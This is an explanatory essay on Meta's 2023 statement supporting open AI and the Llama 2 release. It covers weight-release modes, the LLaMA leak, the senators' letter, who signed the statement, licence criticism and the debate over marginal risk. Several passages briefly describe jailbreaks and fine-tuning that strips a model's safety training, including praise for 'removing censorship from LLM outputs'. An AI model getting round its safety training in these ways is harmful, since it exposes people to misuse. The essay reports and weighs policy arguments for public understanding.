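# Meta's July 2023 "Statement of Support for Meta's Open Approach to Today's AI"

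## The dispute over releasing model weights before July 2023

Meta (2023) published the "Statement of Support for Meta's Open Approach to Today's AI" on 18 July 2023. It is a three-sentence text in favour of open AI development, signed by executives, investors, academics and officials. The statement accompanied the release of Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download and run.

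### Weights and ways of releasing them

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to add abilities or change its behaviour. Fine-tuning can undo safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

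By 2023 most leading companies kept their weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or an API, an interface through which other people's programs send it requests. A model offered only in this way is a closed model. In a gated release, the developer gives the weights to applicants it has approved. In an open-weight release, it lets the public download them. The choice matters most later on, when the developer learns of a fault or of abuse and wants to act:

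| What the developer can still do | Closed model | Gated release | Open-weight release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw access | Yes, by closing an account or the whole service | It can revoke permission, but the copies remain | It can take down its own download page, but the copies remain |
| Monitor use | Yes, since requests pass through its servers | It knows whom it approved, but not what they do with the model | No |
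| Patch the model | Yes, for everyone at once | Only by sending out a new version; the old one still works | Only by publishing a new version; the old one still works |

People can abuse a model even if its weights are private, because both open and closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Open weights also make it possible to tamper with the model itself, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

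Many people in the 2023 dispute said "open source" when they meant open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the two differ because a developer can publish a model's weights but withhold the training code and data.

A gated release depends on every recipient keeping the files private. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a paper from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Solaiman (2023) called gating "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for models that people download. Researchers share things within their own circles, and the developer cannot fully monitor whether they pass the weights on. Solaiman still considered gating worthwhile as a barrier. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

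### From GPT-2 to the first LLaMA

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that OpenAI began in 2015 with a promise to share its research and released its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-2, in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a much smaller version to the public. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, roughly the number of its weights and the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI withheld it for fear that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse.

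In the announcement, Ilya Sutskever and his co-authors called the decision an experiment and admitted they were not sure it was right. They knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. Withholding it would at best limit who did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem.

In May 2019 OpenAI said it would follow a "staged release" of GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects in between. It published a version with 345 million parameters and shared two larger ones with partners in AI and security. OpenAI released the full model in November, nine months after announcing it. It reported that survey participants gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the last step seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that fine-tuned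 versions could produce propaganda for white supremacists and jihadists, among others, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

That result is hard to interpret. The feared surge in fake text had not occurred, which counts against the original alarm. But only partners had the full model for most of those nine months, so the finding is weak evidence about what an immediate open release would have done. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

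From GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI and much of the industry kept their weights private. In Solaiman's chart of releases from 2018 to 2022, language models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Companies gave safety as at least one reason. Björkegren notes that some observers also pointed to a commercial reason, since companies became secretive at about the time the models became worth money.

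Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, presented a language model in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The company argued that restricted access was holding back research on bias, toxicity and false information in such models, and that smaller models would let laboratories without much computing power take part. But it would give the weights only to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry whom it approved case by case, under a noncommercial licence. These limits were meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

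Meta's approval process kept the weights restricted for a week. On 3 March they leaked through a torrent, a file-sharing link, which a user had posted on the message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and stood by its way of releasing models. It also filed takedown requests, which could remove copies from websites. But a torrent passes files directly between users' computers, so there was no central copy to delete.

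Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March that the leak had intensified the argument over open and closed research. Critics of openness were concerned that anyone could now tamper with a powerful model. Some advocates expected the leak to push developers to build safeguards.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. Blumenthal was chair and Hawley ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They wrote that, with so few protections in place, Meta "should have known" that the model would spread. They added that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

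The senators accepted that open access lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. But they argued that, at this stage of the technology, developers of centralised models could respond to abuse more effectively, whereas a model like LLaMA would always be available to criminals once it was released.

As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, but LLaMA wrote it. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since ChatGPT was a finished product with safety training and LLaMA was a raw research model without it. But the raw model was the one now circulating freely, so this difference does not justify Meta's decision.

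The letter contained nine questions, with answers due by 15 June. The senators wanted to know:

- what risk assessment Meta had made before the release, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria;
- what it had done during training to prevent abuse, and since the leak to track and limit it;
- whether it had changed its policies as a result;
- whether it had considered giving researchers an API or a restricted test environment in place of the weights;
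- whether it had any rule for when a model is too capable or too large to make public;
- what documentation of its risk evaluations it could publish;
- whether it had trained LLaMA on its customers' data, and when it used such data for AI research.

VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but told employees that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". Several experts supported open release. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, thought the risk acceptable because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest closed models. A government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had also since released Falcon, a model Manning considered better, so holding LLaMA back would have changed little. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was rebuilding LLaMA's training data in the open, dismissed the worry about spam, saying spammers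 had far cheaper methods. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, read the letter as a threat meant to discourage open releases without passing a law.

Manning's reasoning was sound for a model of LLaMA's strength, but it would not apply to one more capable than anything else available. The senators' question about a capability limit was therefore harder to answer, and the two camps disagreed about it less than their slogans suggest.

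### The two camps in the summer of 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March but disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model. The next day Sutskever, by then the company's chief scientist, gave an interview to The Verge (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). Asked why OpenAI had abandoned its early openness, he replied, "Flat out, we were wrong." He predicted that within a few years everyone would see that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise", because he expected models to make it easy, at some point, to cause a great deal of harm.

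But Sutskever also said that safety was not yet as salient a reason for secrecy as competition. He went further in a Stanford talk, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (Stanford eCorner, 2023), where he called open-sourcing weaker models "a great thing" because it keeps power from concentrating in the companies that build AI. His example of a model too strong to release was one that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, from renting the space and hiring the technicians to running the experiments. Models in April 2023 were nowhere near that capable. Sutskever's remark was thus a forecast about later systems, and it gives little support to the view that releasing something like LLaMA was reckless.

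Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, made the company's case in a Financial Times article. National Technology's *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’* quotes him as arguing that it was "not sustainable" to leave foundational technology with a few large corporations. He pointed to the record of open-source software and said openness would allow outside scrutiny and give small firms and researchers tools they could never build themselves. But Clegg, too, allowed that more advanced AI "may necessitate a different response". Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) adds that he had written, the week before Llama 2 came out, that safety sometimes requires a closed model.

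Both men accepted that some models should be open and that some future ones should not. Neither named a capability at which a real company would have to stop releasing weights, and they disagreed about how urgent it was to identify one.

LeCun's position was less conditional than Clegg's. The senators' letter includes only his commercial argument, and he made his fuller case after the release. In a post that Fortune (2023) reported that December, LeCun wrote that AI systems were on course to hold all human knowledge and culture, and that they had to be open so that everyone could contribute to them. Unlike Clegg's case, which was strongest while models were weak, this argument gets stronger as people depend more on AI, so it has no obvious point at which openness should end.

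The best-known signed statement on AI that spring was the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence hosted by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed it on 30 May, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, as well as Sutskever and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence does not mention weights or openness, so signing it did not imply opposition to open release. Meta's statement, published seven weeks later, was also a very short text with a long list of names.

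### The release of Llama 2

On 18 July Meta dropped the case-by-case approval. It had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA, according to its announcement (Meta, 2023), and it now offered the weights of Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. Microsoft was the "preferred partner" and carried the models on Azure from the first day; Amazon's cloud and Hugging Face offered them too. Meta released the models under its own terms, which Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) described as a "customized partial open source license". Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, contrasted the release with Sutskever's view that open-sourcing AI is "just not wise".

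Meta released the models in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version fine-tuned for conversation, Llama 2-Chat. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's technical paper, also describes a 34-billion-parameter version. Meta delayed that one because of "a lack of time to sufficiently red team" it, meaning to test it by trying to make it misbehave. So Meta held back part of even this open release on safety grounds, even though the model it delayed was not the largest.

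Clegg told Axios that Llama 2 did not belong with the "frontier models" that worried people, and its test scores support this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9, close to the 70.0 of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and well below GPT-4's 86.4. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 29.9 to GPT-4's 67.0.

Meta reported that its staff and outside testers had red-teamed the fine-tuned models, and that it had used the resulting adversarial prompts in further fine-tuning. Human raters also judged the chat models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Touvron and colleagues warned that the content standards used for those ratings probably favoured Meta's models, and that all testing so far had been in English. Clegg said that requests for sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had turned up only "very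 marginal" problems. Meta planned to submit the models for more testing at the DefCon hackathon in August.

Llama 2 users had to agree to an acceptable use policy that ruled out certain purposes. Axios doubted that Meta could enforce it, since people could run the model on their own devices. The red-teaming covered only the fine-tuned chat models, but Meta also published the base models.

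## What the statement said and who signed it

The statement that Meta placed above the list of names is 41 words long. Its three sentences commit a signer to rather different things.

### The three sentences

The first is "We support an open innovation approach to AI." It is not limited to a particular time or type of model, but "open innovation" is a loose phrase. In business writing it usually means developing technology with people outside the firm, which a company can do without publishing anything. Meta's announcement of the same day called Llama 2 "open source", but people could sign the statement without agreeing with that description.

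OpenUK (2023), a non-profit for the British open-technology sector, endorsed the statement word for word on 18 July. In the same press release, it pointed out that Llama 2's licence would not meet the Open Source Definition, so nobody should officially call the model open source. OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, still considered support for the release "a no-brainer" and reported that the board had backed it unanimously.

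The signers made their argument in the second sentence, claiming that "responsible and open innovation" gives "us all a stake in the AI development process" and brings "visibility, scrutiny and trust" to the technology. The claim about scrutiny is the best supported, since anyone with the weights can test a model for as long as they like and publish the results. Meta expected developers and researchers to stress-test the models in this way, and its own teams to use the findings to fix vulnerabilities. Visibility is more limited, because weights do not reveal what data a model was trained on. Trust depends on what the testing finds, and a model that does badly should be trusted less. The claim about a "stake" is the weakest, because people who downloaded Llama 2 could alter their own copies but had no say in what Meta would train next or whether Meta would release it.

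The third sentence is a prediction: "Opening today's Llama models will let everyone benefit from this technology." On a weak reading, it means only that everyone can use the models, directly or through products others build. That was nearly true, although the licence made an exception of the very largest companies. On a strong reading, it means that everyone would be better off even after counting the harms. Supporting that claim would require some estimate of the harms, which the statement doesn't include.

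### "Today's"

Meta seems to have chosen the word "today's" carefully. It is in the statement's title, and Meta used it five times in the release post to describe AI models or technologies. For example, Meta said an open approach was right "for the development of today's AI models". This fits Clegg's concession that more advanced AI might need a different response.

"Today's Llama models" most naturally means the ones Meta had in July 2023. If so, the signers endorsed the release of Llama 2, and perhaps of the first LLaMA, but took no position on any successor. The phrase could also mean that Meta should open whichever Llama models are current, and the statement's first sentence gives that reading some support because it has no time limit. The narrower reading is more convincing, because Meta could have left out "today's" if it had wanted its supporters to back the release of later models.

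Even on the narrow reading, it is unclear when a model stops counting as "today's AI". The cutoff could be a date, a level of capability or a safety test result, and whether a future model is covered could depend on which one is used.

### What the text leaves out

The statement does not mention risk, though it uses the word "responsible". Meta acknowledged in its own announcement that AI "comes with risk" and listed its red-teaming, developer guide and acceptable use policy. The signers did not endorse these or any other measures.

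The statement also does not define "open". It does not mention weights, licences or training data, so a signer could have had any of several kinds of release in mind. It contains no commitment about later models, from Meta or from the signers' own companies. Six weeks earlier, the two senators had asked Meta whether it had a rule for when a model is too capable to make public, and the statement does not address that question.

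It has no demands either. The signers did not ask legislators, regulators or other AI developers to do anything.

Someone could consistently sign the statement whether they wanted every model open or believed that a much stronger model should stay closed. The number of signatories is therefore decent evidence of support for releasing Llama 2, but poor evidence of support for open weights as a general policy.

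### Two versions of the list

The list on Meta's page now has 99 names. A blog that republished the page early on, with a credit to Meta, listed 87. All 87 are still on Meta's list, so Meta has since added 12 people and removed nobody.

The best known of the additions are probably these:

- Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for artificial intelligence, and the only government minister on the list;
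- Tony Xu, co-founder and chief executive of the delivery company DoorDash;
- Vipul Ved Prakash of Together AI, who had dismissed the senators' worry about spam in June;
- Fraser Kelton of the investment firm Spark Capital, a former head of product at OpenAI.

The other eight came from Deutsche Telekom, Accenture, Qualcomm, the AI company Clarifai, the data company DataOcean AI (two people), Georgia Institute of Technology and the Universidad del Externado in Colombia. Meta also edited some entries. It changed "Edwin Chan" of Surge AI to "Edwin Chen", and Garry Tan's title at the start-up investor Y Combinator from partner to president and chief executive.

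Neither version lists every supporter, since both omit OpenUK. Meta did not explain on its page how it found its signers or checked their names. The organisers of the Statement on AI Risk were more open about this, reporting in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that they verified signatories by email or personal contact.

### Who the signers were

The counts below use the affiliations listed on the current page. A few people could go in more than one row, such as Daniel Castaño, who is both a professor and a company founder.

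| Kind of signer | Number | Of whom added later | Examples | Where they worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | 19 | 1 | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), Reid Hoffman (Greylock), Paul Graham (Y Combinator) | All at US firms |
| AI, software and IT companies | 30 | 6 | Drew Houston (Dropbox), Tobi Lütke (Shopify), Julien Chaumond (Hugging Face) | Mostly the US; also Canada, China, India and several African countries |
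| Chipmakers | 4 | 1 | AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm, one each | All at US firms |
| Other companies | 4 | 1 | Xavier Niel (Iliad, telecoms), Francesco Milleri (EssilorLuxottica, eyewear) | Europe and Nigeria |
| Academics | 31 | 2 | Trevor Darrell (Berkeley), Vukosi Marivate (Pretoria), Pushpak Bhattacharyya (IIT Bombay) | US 8, Latin America 7, Africa 5, France 4, India 4, UAE 2, South Korea 1 |
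| Civil society, professional bodies and government | 11 | 1 | Teki Akuetteh (Africa Digital Rights Hub), Wairagala Wakabi (CIPESA), Al Olama | Africa 4, Asia 4, US 2, Mexico 1 |

Of the 99 signatories, 57 are from companies and investment firms. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has seven, more than any other organisation: its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, four partners and an advisor. Y Combinator and the video-call company Zoom have three each.

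Meta described its supporters as diverse and from "around the world", which is fair if judged by country. About 14 of them worked in Africa, including two computer scientists at the University of Kinshasa and the head of the Internet Society's Tanzanian branch. But the signers with the most money in AI were largely American, and several came from the same few firms. Every investor and chipmaker on the list was American, while most of the academics and civil-society signers worked elsewhere.

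Few of the signers were known mainly for work on AI safety, such as studying how people might misuse powerful models or how such models might escape control. Many of the academics worked on machine learning, language processing or computer vision, and others on law or communication.

### Ties to Meta

Three signers sat on Meta's board of directors in July 2023: Andreessen, Houston and Xu. When Xu joined the board in January 2022, Meta (2022) named Andreessen and Houston among the other members. In May 2023 Andreessen filed a *Form 4* (SEC, 2023), which company insiders use to report changes in their holdings to the US securities regulator. Houston's Form 4 for June (SEC, 2023) lists him as a director and records a grant of 1,541 stock units, each worth one Meta share. Meta still listed both men as directors in 2024.

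Three other signatories had been vice-presidents at Facebook, as Meta was then called. Elliot Schrage had run communications and public policy, Dan Rose had run partnerships, and Sam Lessin had run part of product management. By 2023 Rose was at the investment firm Coatue and Lessin was at Slow Ventures.

Meta's page mentions a Facebook connection only for Schrage. It lists the three Meta directors by their outside jobs alone, so a reader who did not know Meta's board would have thought Houston ran an unconnected software company. Leaving out their board seats is a fault in the list, whatever the directors' reasons for signing.

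Business ties were more common. *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (Al-Dahle, 2023), a 28 July post by Meta's vice-president for generative AI, named some of the companies already adopting the models. Besides Amazon and Microsoft, it listed Qualcomm, Intel, Accenture, DoorDash, Dropbox, IBM, Nvidia, Shopify and Zoom. Each of these nine companies had at least one signatory, 12 in total. Hugging Face, whose chief technology officer signed, hosted Llama 2 for download. EssilorLuxottica made Ray-Ban smart glasses with Meta.

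Scale AI and Surge AI are less certain cases. Both sold human-labelled training data, which developers of chat models need in large amounts, so they were at least potential suppliers. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, joined Meta two years later.

Excluding those two, 18 of the 99 signers had an identifiable tie to Meta. Adding Andreessen's six colleagues brings the count to 24, about a quarter. Heath (2023) wrote in a Verge column, *The biggest AI release since ChatGPT*, that many signers had close ties to Meta and Zuckerberg. "Many" is fair, but "close" fits the directors and former executives much better than it fits a company that had just started using a free model.

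The list shows no tie to Meta for most of the academics, or for most of the African, Latin American and Indian signers. These include Marivate in Pretoria, Bhattacharyya in Mumbai, Juliano Maranhão at the University of São Paulo and Tomás Balmaceda in Argentina. This does not prove that they were independent. Meta wrote that its supporters included research institutions working with it on the responsible deployment of large models, but did not name them. The page also has no information about grants.

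A signatory's tie to Meta helps explain why Meta approached them and why they might have found it awkward to refuse, but it does not show that they disbelieved what they signed. Chaumond's company depended on people sharing models, and Prakash had defended open release before Meta published the statement, so both would probably have favoured openness whoever released the model. Their interest was in open models generally rather than in Meta. The chipmakers had a similar interest, because people who run their own models need hardware.

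The directors' signatures are the least informative. The directors had a duty to Meta and held its shares, so they were likely to support its strategy in public whether or not it was wise. A signature from a professor in Kinshasa is more informative, at least about how widely people wanted access to such models. Neither kind of signature is much evidence of whether the release was safe.

### Overlap with the Statement on AI Risk

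On the day of the release, *Meta open-sources large language models for other firms to use* (Hemmadi, 2023) described the signers as "AI optimists" and their statement as an apparent riposte to the Statement on AI Risk. The timing and format make that plausible, but the two statements do not contradict each other, since the Statement on AI Risk does not mention open release.

At least two people signed both Meta's statement and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). Lex Fridman, a research scientist at MIT and a podcaster, had signed the Center's statement by 31 May. Josh Wolfe, co-founder of the investment firm Lux Capital, is not on the list of signatories from that date but is on a later copy from the Center, so he may have signed its statement before or after Meta's.

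Two out of 99 is a small overlap, but the two organisers recruited from different circles, so it is weak evidence that the other signatories disagreed with one another. Some people who signed different statements were close colleagues. At Berkeley, Trevor Darrell and Joseph Gonzalez signed Meta's statement, while Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed the one on risk. At the University of Texas at Austin, Peter Stone signed Meta's statement and Scott Aaronson signed the other.

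People at companies involved in Llama 2 also signed the Statement on AI Risk. Microsoft was Meta's preferred partner for the model, but nobody on Meta's list gave Microsoft as their affiliation. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, had both signed the Statement on AI Risk. Two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, appear on the later copy of that statement.

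Several of the most prominent AI researchers are absent from Meta's list, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio had signed the Statement on AI Risk, but LeCun had not, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported. LeCun worked for Meta, and the list includes no one who gave Meta as their employer. Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li are also missing, as is Christopher Manning, who in June had defended the release of the first LLaMA.

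## The case for openness and the objections to it

The statement gives no evidence for its claims. Meta argued for them in its release post, and some signers did so in articles and interviews. Critics replied over the following months.

### Does everyone benefit?

Like Clegg, Meta argued in its release post that a free model would let small firms and researchers build things they could not otherwise afford. As precedents, it cited React, a framework for building web pages and apps, and PyTorch, a framework for machine learning. Meta's engineers had written and shared both, and both had become industry standards.

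Some evidence of wider use soon appeared. Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023), two signatories at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* that hundreds of small teams and individuals were working to improve open models. Some trained raw models to follow instructions, and others adapted models to run on low-powered machines. As investors in AI start-ups, both writers stood to gain from cheap models, but the activity they described is the kind Meta had predicted.

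The comparison with React and PyTorch has a weakness, which is that Meta shared those under standard open-source licences. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* was more restrictive:

- Anyone could use, copy, change and redistribute the model free of charge, as long as they passed the licence on with it.
- A company needed separate permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before Llama 2's release. Meta could refuse "in its sole discretion".
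- Nobody could use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except models derived from Llama 2.
- Users had to follow the acceptable use policy. It prohibited spam, malware and weapons development, but also military use and the operation of critical infrastructure.
- Anyone who sued Meta, claiming that Llama 2 infringed their intellectual property, lost the licence.

The user limit attracted the most attention. In his Verge column, *The biggest AI release since ChatGPT*, Heath called it "a bit rich" for the signers to promise that Llama 2 would let "everyone" benefit. He thought the limit was aimed at a few competitors, including Snapchat (about 750 million monthly users) and Telegram (more than 800 million). Most other services of that size belonged to companies with their own models, such as Google and ByteDance. Meta would not tell him how it would decide on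 requests or what it would charge. Spokesperson Nisha Deo replied that Llama 2 was "free for the vast majority of users".

Very few companies were over the licence's limit of 700 million users, but "everyone" was still false, and Meta had chosen the exception to suit itself. The licence counted users only at the release date, so a start-up that later grew to a billion users could continue on the same terms. OpenUK, which had endorsed the statement, misunderstood this rule. It thought a company would have to go back to Meta once it passed 700 million users, a figure its chief executive calculated as 13.5% of everyone online.

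The ban on improving other models probably mattered more, though Heath wrote that it surprised nobody in the field. It applied to users of every size, including the researchers and start-ups that Meta had named as beneficiaries. They could build on Llama 2 but could not use its outputs to train their own models. Databricks, a data company with two signatories, was then buying MosaicML, which trained its own language models. Databricks would have had to keep Llama 2's outputs out of that work.

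The main objection to Meta's wording came from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Initiative said it was pleased that Meta had lowered the barriers to powerful AI. But it said that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions", and it asked the company to correct this. Under the definition, a licence may not discriminate against any person or group, as the user limit did, or against any field of use, as the acceptable use policy did.

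The case for the second rule is less obvious, since most people would accept a ban on uses such as spam. The Initiative argued that nobody can know in advance which uses will be valuable. Linux ended up in medical devices and rockets because its licence did not rule them out. Meta's policy restricted work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, where a language model might do a lot of good. Even requiring users to obey the law causes problems when laws conflict or are unjust.

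The Initiative was right about the label, and OpenUK agreed. But the objection applies more to Meta's release post than to the statement, which does not use the term. It also conflicts with the safety objections, because the Initiative wanted Meta to drop its restrictions on use, while safety critics thought those restrictions were far too weak.

### What outsiders could see

With Llama 2, Meta published the models' weights, code for running them and a long technical paper on how it had fine-tuned and tested them. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's test results but withheld its size, training method and training data. Meta did not disclose its training data either. Deo told Heath that the company had "intentionally withheld" it "for competitive reasons", not because of copyright lawsuits. Outsiders knew that the dataset was 40% larger than the first LLaMA's, that most of it dated from before September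 2022, and that Meta had not used its own users' data.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) compared what ten companies disclosed about their main models. It scored each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company states the model's size, and gave one point for each indicator met. The companies could contest their scores before publication. Llama 2 came first with 54 points, against an average of 37 and a low of 12 for Amazon's Titan Text. The table compares Llama 2 with three closed models. Below the first row, each figure is the share of indicators met on that topic.

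| | Llama 2 (Meta) | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | PaLM 2 (Google) | Claude 2 (Anthropic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total out of 100 | 54 | 48 | 40 | 36 |
| Training data | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Computing power used | 57% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Basic facts about the model | 100% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Access to the model | 100% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Capabilities | 60% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Risks | 57% | 57% | 29% | 29% |
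| Usage policy | 40% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Effects on society | 14% | 14% | 14% | 0% |

Llama 2 led mostly because Meta disclosed more about how it had built the model. Releasing the weights also contributed, since the index gives points for access. Meta scored no higher than OpenAI on risks, and no company scored any points for disclosing the copyright status of its data. The signers' claim about visibility therefore holds when Llama 2 is compared with closed models in 2023, though its lead over GPT-4 was fairly small.

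It has held up less well since. In the most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), Meta's score fell to 31 from 60 the previous year, below the average of about 41. Meta started first among the six companies scored every year and is now last. The 2025 edition used stricter indicators, so the two scores are not fully comparable, but Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost six points or fewer under the same change.

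One reason for the fall was that Meta released the weights for Llama 4, its main model at the time, but published no technical report. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against assuming that a company which releases weights will be open about anything else. But IBM, another developer of open models, scored 95 and disclosed enough for outsiders to replicate its training data.

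The Open Source Initiative later wrote a definition of open-source AI that requires developers to release their code and weights, along with enough information about the training data for others to copy the model. Llama does not meet it. As The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community* reports, Meta still calls its models open source and argues that openness should be a spectrum, because large models are so costly and complex to develop. It adds that very few models meet the definition. A spectrum is a sensible way to describe releases, but it is a poor argument for calling Llama open source, since that term refers to one end of the spectrum.

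### Does scrutiny make models safer?

Meta also wrote that open release was safer because outsiders would stress-test the models. This is the usual argument for open-source software, in which more people look for flaws, they report what they find, and users get the fix.

The first two steps carry over well to language models. Researchers with the weights can study a model's inner workings and repeat one another's experiments. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned from an international group of experts, also states that open weights help researchers detect flaws.

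The comparison fails at the third step. According to the same report, a developer cannot recall or update every copy. Most users of ordinary software want the repair because the flaw puts them at risk, but a language model's flaw may be that it helps someone harm others, and that person has a reason to keep the old version. Users can also fine-tune a model to remove its safety training.

Supporters of open models did not dispute this last point. Bornstein and Radovanovic listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the projects they admired. Some of that work probably corrected models that refused harmless requests, since developers often make new chat models too cautious. But the same freedom lets people remove refusals of harmful requests, and a developer who releases a model's weights cannot make one change possible without the other.

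Amjad Masad, the head of the programming company Replit and another signatory, suggested that Meta had taken a risk. "It takes a certain amount of guts to release an open-source language model," he said on a podcast, as quoted in *Meta made its Llama 2 AI model open-source because 'Zuck has balls'*. He mentioned the "political heat" on Meta in particular. In these remarks he praised Zuckerberg's nerve but did not address whether the risk was worth taking.

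A better reply is that scrutiny mainly improves later models. Researchers who find a weakness in Llama 2 cannot repair every copy, but they can help developers, including those of closed models, avoid it next time. This benefit is largest when the flawed model cannot do much damage in the meantime, so the stress-testing argument is fairly strong for a model like Llama 2 and gets weaker as models become more dangerous.

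### The protest at Meta's office

On 29 September 2023 protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco. In their notice, the organisers called for Meta to stop releasing model weights, which they described as "irreversible proliferation" (insideHPC, *Protestors to Meta AI*, 2023). Holly Elmore, an advocate of pausing AI development, organised the protest. Elmore also asked the company to take responsibility for harms its models caused, in a call posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people concerned about AI risk (*Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, 2023). Elmore called Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe" because anyone could remove their safety measures.

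The most popular reply was a criticism from within the AI safety community. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that current models were "not dangerous on anywhere near the level" that most people in the field worried about. He advised the protesters to base their objections to Meta's policy on what future models might do. He expected the Llama models already released to do considerably more good than harm. He feared that if campaigners wrongly called them unsafe, people would hold the mistake against proposals about much greater dangers five or ten years later.

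Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe and that later ones would be even less safe. Others thought the distinction mattered less in a protest than in drafting a law, since the public would hardly notice it. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, agreed with Ngo that the Llama models were not dangerous yet but planned to attend the protest anyway. He argued that if Meta kept releasing its models, terrorists would eventually be able to use one, and that a single biological attack would probably cancel out all the benefits.

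Ngo was right about Llama 2, and the protesters had a reasonable case about the policy. A company that waits for a dangerous model before adopting a rule may notice the danger only after the release, when it can no longer act. That is a reason to test each model and set a limit in advance, but it does not show that Meta should have kept Llama 2 closed.

Elmore's original call also accused Meta of exploiting the goodwill of the open-source community, citing the Open Source Initiative. Ngo called this "the exact opposite of the other objections". Steven Byrnes, another commenter, pointed out that the accusation could backfire badly, because if Meta responded by removing its restrictions, the protesters would have to complain that it had made things worse. Elmore deleted the accusation before the protest.

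### Marginal risk

Much of the later argument is about marginal risk, the risk an open model adds when people already have closed models, web searches and other tools. Releasing a model adds little risk if it gives a criminal only what a search engine would. By early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, there was broad agreement that open releases should be judged by their marginal risk.

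In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some models in the near future could be too dangerous to open, at least at first, and that developers could obtain many of the benefits of openness by other means, such as giving selected researchers access. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues focused on evidence about existing models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed starting with a specific threat, such as phishing, and establishing how serious it already is and how well existing defences work before estimating the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. They found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps, so the evidence was insufficient to say how large the marginal risk was.

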